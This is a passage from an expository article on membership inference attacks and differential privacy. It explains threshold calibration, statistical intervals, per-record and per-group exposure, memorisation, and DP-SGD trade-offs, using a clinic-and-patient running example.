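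The ratio of test loss to training loss is only a rough guide to the attack's success, since the baseline shopping model leaked more than the second CIFAR-10 model despite a slightly lower ratio (1.7 against 1.9). Readers also need to consider the ratio together with accuracy. In one test, extreme weight decay lowered the ratio to 1 and the TPR to the level of guessing, but the model then got only 19% of new images right.

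### Why thresholds transfer poorly

An outsider like Bob has no membership labels for the target model with which to choose a threshold. Jayaraman and colleagues earlier proposed that attackers train a similar model and choose the threshold on that. Jebreel and Sánchez do this with LiRA, taking the median of the thresholds from the other 255 models. The resulting precision on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the training recipe, the prior and the FPR the attacker aims for.

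| Training | FPR goal 0.001%, prior 10% | FPR goal 0.001%, prior 1% | FPR goal 0.1%, prior 10% | FPR goal 0.1%, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99% | 95% | 92% | 51% |
| Stronger limits on overfitting | 91% | 67% | 73% | 22% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 71% | 49% | 37% | 5% |

When Jebreel and Sánchez used the target's labels at the 0.001% setting, precision was 100% for every recipe and prior. This was almost inevitable because each model has only 25,000 non-members. The limit of 0.001% amounts to a quarter of a record, so the tester has to set the threshold above the highest-scoring non-member, which leaves no false positives.

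A threshold taken from other models may be below that score. For models trained with the stronger limits, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the goal, and varied greatly between targets. The 71% in the table is also an average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

Small differences between models have a large effect on very low false positive rates (FPRs). Suppose non-members' scores follow a normal curve, and the target's curve sits half a standard deviation higher than the shadow models' curves. A threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1% would then give about 0.5%, and one meant to give 0.001% would give about 0.008%. Such differences arise because training involves random choices, so two models trained the same way can be equally accurate but differ in confidence. If the target is overfitted, many members score so far above the threshold that the error in the FPR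 hardly matters. Better training moves members' scores closer to non-members' scores, and a few extra false positives can then outnumber the true positives.

The threshold problem is much smaller at an FPR of 0.1%. At a prior of 10%, the TPRs measured with the target's labels give a precision of about 76% for the second recipe and 37% for the third, compared with 73% and 37% with the borrowed thresholds. The low precision at this FPR comes almost entirely from the weaker signal.

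### One threshold for many records

Even an accurate overall FPR may be wrong for a particular person. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when testers pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold, the pooled FPR is the average of the individual records' FPRs. This applies even to LiRA, which fits separate curves for each record. In the earlier example, a likelihood ratio of 65 gave Alice an FPR of 0.1%. Carol's curves were only 0.5 apart, so her score would have to be more than eight standard deviations above her non-member average to reach the same ratio. Her FPR is therefore practically zero.

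Jälkö and colleagues suggest subtracting each record's non-member average from its score and dividing by its non-member standard deviation. If the normal curves fit the scores, every record then has the same FPR at any threshold. They compared the results with individual estimates from 4,096 shadow models. Pooling the raw likelihood ratios overstated the average TPR, while the adjusted scores came close to the individual estimates with as few as 64 models.

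They also found a bias in how testers train shadow models. Testers usually draw each training set from one fixed pool, often taking half of it each time. Because the training sets overlap, the models differ less than models trained on fresh data would. By a standard formula from survey sampling, drawing half the pool halves the variance due to sampling.

The effect can be large. If Alice's true standard deviation is 1 and all of it comes from sampling, the measured value is about 0.71. Her two curves then appear 2.8 standard deviations apart instead of 2, and her TPR at an FPR of 0.1% appears to be 40% instead of 14%. In practice, some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which the overlap doesn't reduce, so a correction that ignores this randomness can overshoot. Jälkö and colleagues recommend at least the simple correction in every test with shadow models. They also propose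 a more accurate correction, which separates the two sources of variation but requires training on pools of different sizes.

Even a well-measured average TPR is of little use for judging the risk to the most vulnerable people. Jälkö and colleagues cite a result by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which the TPR reached 99.9% for individual records while the average was 4%, both at an FPR of 0.1%.

### What an auditor may know

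Unlike Bob, the clinic knows who its members are. An audit should find out how much the model could reveal in the worst case, so there is little reason to make the auditor guess at the threshold. *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes audits that give testers far more access. The testers insert canaries, which are records designed to leak as much as possible, and in some set-ups they also see intermediate versions of the model during training. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that thresholds set on the target give an upper bound for an auditor. Their lower figures for precision estimate what a well-equipped outsider could achieve.

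This is a good reason to use the labels, but it doesn't justify choosing a threshold and measuring its errors on the same records. If the auditor puts the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member in the test, the measured FPR is zero whatever the true rate is. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), the testers fix a set of thresholds in calibration runs and measure the errors in separate runs. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) splits the shadow models similarly and uses a third group to choose vulnerable records, so that lucky scores don't influence both the choice and the result. With a single model, the clinic could set the threshold on half of its known members and non-members and test it on the other half.

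### Measuring rates near zero

A separate test set doesn't help much if it is too small. In the earlier test, the clinic's strict threshold flagged 8 of 100 members and none of 100 non-members, so the measured FPR is zero and the precision appears to be 100% at any prior. But an attack with a true FPR of 2.95% would have a 5% chance of producing no false positives among 100 non-members. With that FPR, even if the true TPR is 8%, the precision would be about 23% at a prior of 10%.

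This calculation is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution to find the range of true rates compatible with a count. When the count is zero, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. To show that an FPR is below 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 non-members and no false positives. For 0.001%, it would need about 300,000 non-members, again with no false positives. A test on a single CIFAR-10 model with 25,000 non-members can show, at best, that the FPR is below about 0.012%.

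*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that these intervals cover the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, and usually more often, so they tend to be too wide. It recommends one-sided intervals where only the upper limit matters, as when auditors convert error rates into a privacy guarantee. Jeffreys intervals come closer to the stated confidence level but are only approximate.

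The same problem affects the TPR, and *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals there too. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) uses a simpler check, based on how often random picking would find as many members before making the allowed number of false accusations. With equal numbers of members and non-members, random picking finds at least five members before its first mistake about 3% of the time. In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that would appear as a TPR of 0.5% at an FPR of 0.1%, which seems five times better than chance but is based on only five people.

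None of these intervals covers the randomness of training. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports attacks on a small language model fine-tuned on clinical notes. The best attack had an AUC of 0.884, and resampling the test records gave a standard deviation of only 0.002. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning twice, changing only the random seed, the AUC was 0.828 and 0.827. The AUCs of all five attacks they tried dropped by a similar amount, and the ranking stayed the same. A test on one model can therefore be good evidence of which attack is better even when it is poor evidence of how much the training method leaks. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* includes training randomness in its intervals by resampling seeds as well as target records.

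### Whether a second run flags the same people

Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the second training recipe, changing only the random seeds. They counted a record as flagged in a run if the attack identified it as a member for at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At an FPR goal of 0.001%, about 50% of the records flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Across all 12 runs, only 367 (7.6%) of the 4,833 records flagged at least once were flagged every time. At an FPR goal of 0.1%, the overlap was 52% for two runs and 15% for all 12.

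The 50% agreement between pairs of runs is a better guide than the 12-run figures to what a second audit would find. Each additional run can only shrink the group that every run flags and enlarge the group that at least one run flags, so the overlap would fall even if every pair of runs agreed equally well. Even 50% agreement is poor if the clinic wants a definite list of patients to protect.

The ranking from most to least exposed is steadier, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between runs. Two runs shared on average 330 of their top 500 records, and about 70% of the records that dropped out were still in the top 3%. Ranking also flags fewer records in total. Taking the top 2.24% from each run put about as many records on all 12 lists as the 0.001% threshold did, but only 2,280 records appeared on at least one list, compared with 4,833 for the threshold. The clinic would do better to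 protect a generous share of the top of the ranking than to rely on the few records above an extreme threshold.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports similar instability in language models, where the guess about a single record can change with the random seed and the target model. This instability doesn't make a deployed model safe. Alice is exposed to the one model the clinic put online, and that model can leak her record even if retraining would have hidden it.

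### Different attacks find different members

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, kept the target model fixed and varied the attack. They built six versions of each of seven attacks, using different random seeds, and compared them on five datasets. At a false positive rate of 10%, the average overlap between the members found by two versions of the same attack was below 40%. The exception was the global loss threshold, which flags the same records every time because it involves no randomness. Most of the variation came from how the attacker shuffled and divided the data for the shadow models, and the models' initial parameters made little difference.

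Different attack methods agreed even less. Wang and colleagues compared the members that all six versions of each attack found. For most pairs of attacks, the overlap was below 10%, and stricter FPRs reduced it further. One reason is that the attacks use different signals, such as the final loss, the full list of probabilities, or how the loss changes during training. Two attacks with the same TPR can therefore expose different patients, and an audit with only one of them would miss some people at risk.

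To use this variety, Wang and colleagues combined four of the attacks. They accepted a flag from one method only if all six of its versions agreed, and pooled the accepted flags. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, the combination reached a TPR of 5%, compared with 1% for the best single attack. They set the thresholds with the target's labels, so an outsider would probably gain less.

Their LiRA attack used only 20 shadow models and had a TPR of just 0.5%. They found that adding shadow models made repeated versions only slightly more consistent. But Jebreel and Sánchez cite a 2025 comparison by Pollock and colleagues in which LiRA, at an FPR of 0.1%, found nearly all the vulnerable records that its competitors found. The disagreement between methods may therefore be largest when auditors can't train many shadow models, which is also when combining several attacks that need little compute is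 most useful.

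## Which records and datasets are most exposed

Truex and colleagues called vulnerability to membership inference data-driven after running the same kind of attack on decision trees trained on seven datasets. These were US census records, handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, and four versions of a shopping dataset that sorted customers into 10, 20, 50 or 100 types. Attack accuracy ranged from 60% on the census records to 96% on the shopping data with 100 types.

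They offered two explanations. The first is that a model with more classes divides the space of possible records into smaller regions, so each training record has more effect on the boundaries. The second is that a record unlike the rest of its class shifts the boundaries more than a near-copy does. The shopping data fit the first explanation, since attack accuracy rose from 82% with ten customer types to 96% with 100, while the variation within types hardly changed. But using more types also leaves fewer customers in each, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes.

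The same researchers later varied the size of a class directly in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019). The automobile class of CIFAR-10 was less vulnerable than average when all classes were the same size, but became steadily more vulnerable as its share of the data shrank.

### Datasets, records and memorisation

These figures are averages over a dataset or a class. A single record's vulnerability is how often an attack correctly identifies whether the record was in the training data, across many models trained with and without it. Memorisation is how much adding the record to the training data changes the probability that the model predicts it correctly, a measure that doesn't involve an attacker.

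*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced this definition of memorisation and showed that memorisation, averaged over all records, equals the expected accuracy gap between training data and new data. Yeom and colleagues proved that this gap is also the advantage of an attacker who flags everyone the model diagnoses correctly as a training-set member.

A single record can be highly vulnerable even if it is barely memorised. In the earlier LiRA example, Alice's scores averaged 2 in models trained without her and 4 in models trained with her. About 98% of the models trained without her and nearly all of those trained with her would give her correct diagnosis a probability above one half, so her memorisation is at most about 0.02. LiRA still has an advantage of 0.68 against her, because it uses the difference in confidence between the two groups of models.

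### A membership probability for each record

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a privacy risk score, which is the probability that a record is a member given the model's output for it. With π as the prior, Bayes' theorem gives

risk score = π × P(output | member) / [π × P(output | member) + (1 − π) × P(output | non-member)]

To estimate the two probabilities, an auditor trains a shadow model and reduces each of its outputs to one number, which is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The auditor then counts how often members and non-members in each class produce each value. Suppose 30% of the shadow model's pneumonia members and 10% of its pneumonia non-members have values in the same narrow range as Alice's. Her score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 if the prior probability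 of membership is 50%, and 0.25 if it is 10%.

Song and Mittal tested whether the scores behave like probabilities by grouping records with similar scores and counting how many were members. On three models of shopping records, the typical error was between 0.05 and 0.09, compared with about 0.25 for the outputs of a neural network trained to recognise members. The highest scores were less reliable. On a model trained on Texas hospital stays, only 85% of the records with a score of 1 were members.

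Scores varied widely within a single model. In the Texas model, average scores for the larger classes ranged from 0.50 to 0.90. Across all classes, the average scores closely followed the gap between training and test performance (correlation 0.94). On the shopping data, one defence lowered the average score but pushed a few members above 0.8, which no member reached without the defence.

Like the original shadow-model attack, the score doesn't account for how difficult each patient's case is. A high score therefore means that such outputs usually come from members, but the model might have given the same output for Alice without her record.

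### Leverage and loss

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate the effect of leaving a record out without training any shadow models. They start from linear regression, where a record's leverage, *h*, measures how unusual its features are on a scale from 0 to 1. Leverage determines how far training on a record reduces the model's error on it:

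error after training with the record = (1 − *h*) × error after training without it

Suppose a model that predicts drug doses would be wrong by 10 mg for a patient if her record were left out of training. If her age, weight and test results are ordinary and *h* is 0.01, including her record reduces the error to 9.9 mg and the squared error from 100 to about 98. If the combination is unusual and *h* is 0.5, the error falls to 5 mg and the squared error to 25. LiRA uses this kind of drop as its signal.

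The trained model's own error and the leverage are enough to estimate the drop:

score = 2 × (error with the record)² × *h* / (1 − *h*)

This gives about 2 for the ordinary patient and 50 for the unusual one, while the true drops are 2 and 75. The score understates the effect at high leverage but ranks the two patients correctly. A patient leaves a large trace only if they are unusual and the model would have predicted their dose badly without their record.

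For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues applied a version of the formula to the last layer, which is linear, and treated that layer's inputs as the features. To test the score, they ran LiRA with 200 shadow models and identified the 1% of records whose membership it predicted correctly most often. They counted how many of these were in the top 5% by their own score. Selecting 5% of all records at random would find 5% of them on average.

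| Data and model | Found by leverage and loss | Found by loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, last layer on a pretrained network | 90% | 74% |
| House prices, neural network | 75% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 63% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 37% | 24% |
| Film reviews, fully fine-tuned language model | 29% | 28% |
| House prices, linear (ridge) regression | 13% | 12% |
| Film reviews, last layer on a language model | 8% | 11% |

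*The table omits a dataset of only 768 records, on which the results were erratic.*

Computing the score took between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the time needed to train the shadow models. That makes it useful as a first filter, but on CIFAR-100 it missed nearly two thirds of the records that LiRA ranked as most exposed. The low figure for ridge regression is surprising because the theory was developed for linear models. Plausibly, a simple model with thousands of training records leaks so little that LiRA's ranking is mostly noise. The score also agrees more closely with LiRA than with RMIA, particularly in regression, because RMIA measures the effect of replacing Alice's record with another, not of leaving it out.

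### How exposure falls as classes grow

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, worked out how quickly vulnerability falls as each class gets more examples. They began with a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly:

1. Each class has a centre, and its records follow a normal distribution around that centre.
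2. The trainer draws 2*S* records per class and picks a random half of them for training, so each class has about *S* training records.
3. The trainer averages the training records in each class. These averages are the whole model.
4. To classify a record, the model computes its inner product with each class average, a measure of similarity, and picks the class with the highest result.
5. The attacker sees the inner product of Alice's record with the average for her class and guesses whether her record is part of that average.

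Alice's record makes up 1/*S* of the average, so including it shifts her score by an amount proportional to 1/*S*. The score also varies with the choice of the other patients, and the standard deviation of an average of *S* records is proportional to 1/√*S*. The attack depends on the ratio of the two:

shift / standard deviation ∝ (1/*S*) / (1/√*S*) = 1/√*S*

When a record shifts its score by a small fraction of a standard deviation, the attacker's advantage (TPR − FPR) is roughly proportional to the shift. Having four times as many examples per class halves the shift, and so roughly halves the advantage. For example, if Alice's record shifts her score by 0.2 standard deviations with 100 patients per diagnosis, it shifts it by 0.1 with 400. At an FPR of 10%, the TPR then falls from 14.0% to 11.9%. Her distance from the class centre affects the size of the advantage, but not how fast it falls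 as examples are added.

To see whether real models behave this way, Tobaben and colleagues trained a new last layer on a large pretrained image network, using several datasets of varying size. They ran LiRA with 256 shadow models and fitted the equation

log(TPR − FPR) = β_S × log *S* + β_C × log *C* + β₀

where *C* is the number of classes. At an FPR of 0.1%, the equation explained 93% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.93). It also predicted results for a different pretrained network fairly well (R² = 0.79). At the higher FPRs, β_S was close to the theoretical −0.5.

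More classes also increased vulnerability, though less consistently. The simple model predicts no such effect once *S* is fixed, so part of the effect that Truex and colleagues attributed to the number of classes may have come from fewer examples per class.

The risk to the most exposed record fell much more slowly than the risk to the others as the number of examples grew. The researchers measured each record's TPR on a two-class dataset of tissue images and fitted the same kind of line to several quantiles. The slopes were between −0.48 and −0.57 for the quantiles, but −0.27 for the single most exposed record. With 100 times as many examples, a slope of −0.5 reduces the advantage by a factor of 10, and a slope of −0.27 by a factor of about 3.5.

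The measurement may account for some of this difference. A larger dataset has more records, and so more chances of an extreme one. Each record's TPR also comes from only about 128 models trained on it, so the highest value is probably partly due to luck. Above about 33,000 examples per class, the slope steepened to −0.35.

Tobaben and colleagues compared these results with the limits set by differential privacy. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can change the outcome of training, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. At ε = 1, the TPR cannot exceed about 27% when the FPR is 10%. With two classes, the fitted lines fall to this level at about 160 examples per class for the average record and about 7 million for the most exposed one. At an FPR of 0.1%, even the average record needs 19,000 examples per class to match the limit.

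The figure of 7 million is extrapolated far beyond the data, so a slightly different slope would change it greatly. Reaching the same TPR also doesn't provide the same protection as differential privacy, which protects every record, including against attacks nobody has tried yet.

The power law has only been shown for fine-tuned models. The fitted equation underestimated the vulnerability of image models trained from scratch in the original LiRA experiments. Two likely reasons are that training from scratch fits every parameter to the sensitive data and that the attack in those experiments also queried altered copies of each image. The power law may not hold at all for large networks trained from scratch.

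The simple model also assumes that very few records lie extremely far from their class centre, which may be wrong for patients with unusual conditions. The square-root rule could fail if an attacker already knows many of the other training records, because the attacker then faces less random variation.

### Why rare examples may need memorising

Feldman argues that accurate models require some exposure. In his account, each class is a mixture of subpopulations with a long-tailed distribution, meaning a few are common and many are rare. A training set will therefore contain many subpopulations with a single example each.

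Suppose the clinic's 10,000 records include one patient with each of several rare conditions. If a condition affects about one patient in 10,000, the clinic can expect to see another case among its next 10,000 patients, and a model that memorised the first diagnosis may get the second one right. If the condition affects one in ten million, memorising the diagnosis is almost useless. A single example doesn't show how common a condition is, so a training procedure that memorises the useful examples must memorise the useless ones too.

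Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 records. The subpopulation frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the records are the only example of their subpopulation. A procedure that doesn't fit these records well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15% with ten equal-sized classes.

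The argument holds only if the model can't infer the label from the other records. It also covers only the label, so it doesn't show that a model must memorise the rest of a patient's file. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by suggesting that memorising rare examples can help models handle new combinations of rare features.

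Pretraining seems to reduce the need for memorisation. Tobaben and colleagues cite a study by Feldman and Zhang in which fine-tuned networks memorised far less than networks trained from scratch. A clinic that starts from a good public model may therefore be able to diagnose rare conditions with less exposure of its patients' records.

### Unequal exposure between groups

If rare examples are more exposed, small groups of people should be too. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, using artificial data with two groups. They kept one group at 2,500 records and varied the other from 2,500 down to 100. The second group became more exposed relative to the first as it shrank. With neural networks, exposure differed slightly even when the groups were the same size, probably because the second group was designed to be harder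 to learn.

A low average can hide such differences. On census data, a small neural network had an average advantage of only 0.4%, but vulnerability differed between racial groups by more than chance would explain. On 50,000 Texas hospital records, a larger network had an average advantage of 6.6%, and vulnerability differed between almost every pair of racial groups. Kulynych and colleagues warn of "privacy-washing", in which a company uses a reassuring average to hide a minority's exposure.

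Small groups are also the hardest to measure. The researchers attacked models that ignored their training data and so could not leak anything. One published type of attack still showed an advantage of about 4% for a group of 50, because it picks the best threshold for each group using the same records it is tested on. With so few records, some threshold will separate members from non-members by luck. Claims about minority exposure need to be checked by running the same attack on a model that cannot leak.

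Fairness constraints, as well as group size, can affect how exposed a group's records are. When Kulynych and colleagues forced the hospital model to produce similar outputs for all racial groups, significant differences in exposure appeared between the largest group and several others, whereas the unconstrained model had shown none. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports higher leakage for minority subgroups in every dataset it examined. It also reports that some fairness methods reduce this leakage, while others shift it unevenly between groups.

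Feldman's theory predicts that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most for rare subgroups, because the model depends most on memorised examples there. A clinic that limits memorisation to protect its minority patients' privacy could therefore give them worse diagnoses.

### Removing the most exposed records

The clinic could instead drop the most exposed patients from the training data. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 small models, ranked the 50,000 training images by how often LiRA guessed their membership correctly, and removed the top 5,000. Most of the removed images were atypical, and some had wrong labels.

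Before the removal, LiRA found 1.5% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. Among the 45,000 images that would remain, it found only 0.1%, so the researchers expected that rate after retraining, but it was 0.6%. Removing the images reduced the leakage but also exposed images that had been safe before.

The researchers ruled out several explanations:

- Noise in the ranking was negligible. Flags from a single model can change between training runs, but averages over two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the top 5,000 images.
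- The smaller dataset was not the cause, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success almost unchanged.
- Removing outliers might have freed capacity in the model to memorise other images. But when the researchers added 5,000 new outliers with random labels, the remaining images stayed just as exposed.
- The effect persisted after they removed duplicate images from the dataset.

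The cause seems to be local. For ten of the newly exposed images, removing all 5,000 outliers raised the attacker's advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing 25 images chosen for each target produced more than half of that increase. For ten random images, the same procedure added 0.08.

This fits Feldman's account. If two patients share a rare condition, the model can learn about each from the other's record. Once the clinic removes one record, the other is the only example left. An audit therefore applies only to the exact dataset used to train the model, and one patient's deletion request can make another patient easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could even choose which records to have deleted to expose a particular person.

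### A wrong label, a duplicate and a rare disease

Suppose a clerk enters a textbook case of pneumonia as asthma. The clinic has hundreds of pneumonia patients, so models trained without this record would almost never predict "asthma" for it. If the clinic's model has fitted the wrong label, memorisation is close to 1 and the record is highly exposed to anyone who has it as the clerk entered it. Bob, who knows that the patient had pneumonia, would check the loss for pneumonia, find it unusually high, and probably conclude that she was never a patient there. Memorising the wrong label doesn't improve accuracy, since the model can learn the right one from the other pneumonia cases. A model with stronger limits on overfitting might not fit the wrong label at all, which would make the record much less exposed.

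If Alice's record is in the database twice, removing one copy changes little because the other remains, so each copy's memorisation score is close to zero. An attack on a single copy also does badly. For five CIFAR-10 images with duplicates, removing the one or two duplicates of each raised the attacker's advantage by an average of 42 percentage points. Leverage is misleading in the same way, since neither of two identical records can have a leverage above 0.5.

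But Bob wants to know whether Alice was a patient, not how many rows she has. He has to tell a model trained on two copies of her record from a model trained on none, which is easier than telling one copy from none. The clinic should therefore measure exposure per patient, by leaving out all of a patient's records together.

A patient who is the only one with her disease can have the same memorisation score as a patient whose record is mislabelled, because in both cases the model predicts the recorded diagnosis correctly only if it trained on that record. *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a record's effect on the model's prediction for that same record cannot separate useful rare examples from useless or mislabelled ones. The two records differ in how they affect predictions for other people, since hers may help the model diagnose the next patient with the disease.

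One member's exposure barely changes the dataset's average. Even if an attack identified that member every time, this would add only 0.01 percentage points to the average true positive rate over 10,000 members.

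## Differential privacy as an upper limit and audits as a lower limit

Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any attack can reveal, and the clinic achieves it by adding random noise during training.

Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and every set S of possible models,

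P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, adding Alice's record makes no difference to the probability of any model. A larger ε allows a larger difference. δ allows for rare failures and has to be small. With 10,000 patients, a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's file would satisfy the definition with ε close to 0 and δ of about 1/10,000. Researchers therefore usually set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

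### What the definition implies for an attack

Suppose D contains Alice's record and D′ does not. Let S be all the models that would lead Bob to flag her. The probability of getting such a model is his TPR if the clinic trained with her record and his FPR if it trained without it. The definition therefore gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

A companion limit covers missed members. Let S now be all the models that would lead Bob not to flag her, and swap the two datasets. Then 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

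1 − TPR ≥ e^−ε × (1 − δ − FPR)

Neither step depends on how Bob decides, so the limits hold for any attack, even one by someone who knows every other record in the dataset. The table shows them at an FPR of 0.1% and a δ of 0.00001.

| ε | Highest possible TPR | Precision at that TPR, with a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99% |

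At ε = 8, the first formula gives a useless limit of 298%, so the 99.97% comes from the companion limit. A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore rules out almost nothing at this FPR.

### Why models with a large ε may still resist attacks

Companies often deploy models with an ε of 7 or more, and these models have withstood the best known membership attacks. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers two reasons. The differential privacy guarantee covers an attacker who knows every record except one, and real attackers know much less. It also covers the worst possible dataset, and a real dataset may be easier to protect.

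One study modelled an attacker weaker than the worst case, who knows a pool of records and that a random half of them were used for training, but not which half. It analysed the exponential mechanism, a private procedure that picks one answer from a fixed list and favours answers that fit the data. For some populations, a guarantee of ε = 7.5 against the worst-case attacker amounted to ε = 0.1 against the weaker one, who could correctly guess whether a record was used at most 52.5% of the time. The gap between the two guarantees shrank as the records became more spread out, because outliers are easier to identify.

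This result makes it plausible that real models resist attacks, but it doesn't prove that any of them do, because choosing from a fixed list is much simpler than training a neural network. The result also depends on what the attacker knows, and a partner hospital that supplied half of the clinic's records would know more than the modelled attacker. If the clinic's model has ε = 8 and LiRA fails against it, that failure is evidence about LiRA on this dataset, but the differential privacy guarantee still allows a better attack to succeed almost every time.

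### DP-SGD step by step

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. DP-SGD limits how much any record can contribute to it and hides the contribution in noise:

1. The trainer includes each record in the current batch with a fixed probability *q*. If *q* is 1%, the clinic's batches average 100 patients.
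2. The trainer computes a separate gradient for each patient in the batch.
3. If a gradient is longer than a threshold *c*, the trainer clips it to that length. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × *c*.
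5. The trainer uses the noisy total, usually divided by the batch size, to update the model, and repeats the process with a new batch.
6. A program called a privacy accountant works out the total ε for all the steps.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a simple version of the accounting. It uses Rényi differential privacy, a related measure that adds up from step to step. Over *T* steps,

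total = *T* × ln(1 + *q*² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

If Alice is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, no attack can guess which she is with accuracy above ½ + ½√((e^total − 1)/(e^total + 3)). With *q* at 1%, 1,000 steps and σ = 1, the total is 0.17 and the limit on accuracy is 61%. Halving the noise raises the total to 5.3 and the limit to 99.5%. Current accountants calculate tighter limits, which are similarly sensitive to noise.

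### What it costs

Clipping and noise both make the updates less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites CIFAR-10 results up to 2022, in which the best private models reached about 60% accuracy at ε = 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80%. Models trained without DP exceed 99%.

Starting from a public model helps, though less for medical images than for everyday photographs. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a network pretrained on public photographs. It reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. On about 35,000 retinal images of patients with varying degrees of diabetic eye disease, the AUC of its diagnoses was 69% at ε = 1, 79% at ε = 3 and 81% at ε = 8, compared with 84% without DP. The best published result without DP was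 95%, so the comparison with 84% understates the performance a clinic would lose by using DP. They also found that several techniques that reliably improve private training on CIFAR-10 had mixed effects on medical images.

Private training takes more computation largely because it needs big batches. The noise in step 4 is the same size however many records are in the batch, so averaging over more records reduces its effect. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels. For a given amount of computation, the best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one, with the saved computation going into larger batches or more steps. Beyond some point, more computation barely helped unless the trainer also had more data or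 accepted a larger ε.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP. It was the largest such model with public weights at its release. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. The batch size matters because noise adds up across a billion parameters. At Google's noise setting, the noise in an average over 1,000 sequences would be about 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. With 518,000 sequences, it is about 4% of that length.

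VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2, and Google found no memorised text when it tested about a million training samples. On trivia questions, VaultGemma got 11% right, compared with 40% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On easy school science questions, VaultGemma scored 52%, Gemma 3 71% and GPT-2 51%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in generated text. On science topics, the average factual accuracy score was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. DP may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma also uses an older architecture and training recipe than Gemma 3.

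### One record, one document or one person

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. If a hospital trains on it with ε = 1 per image, a patient with four images has a weaker guarantee of ε = 4, because removing the images one at a time applies the definition four times and the factors of e^ε multiply. At an FPR of 0.1%, the highest possible TPR against that patient rises from about 0.3% to more than 5%.

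VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A long document may span several sequences, and several short documents may share a sequence. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, the same multiplication gives ε = 14, which limits almost nothing. Even a per-document guarantee would not fully protect a fact about Alice that appears in many documents.

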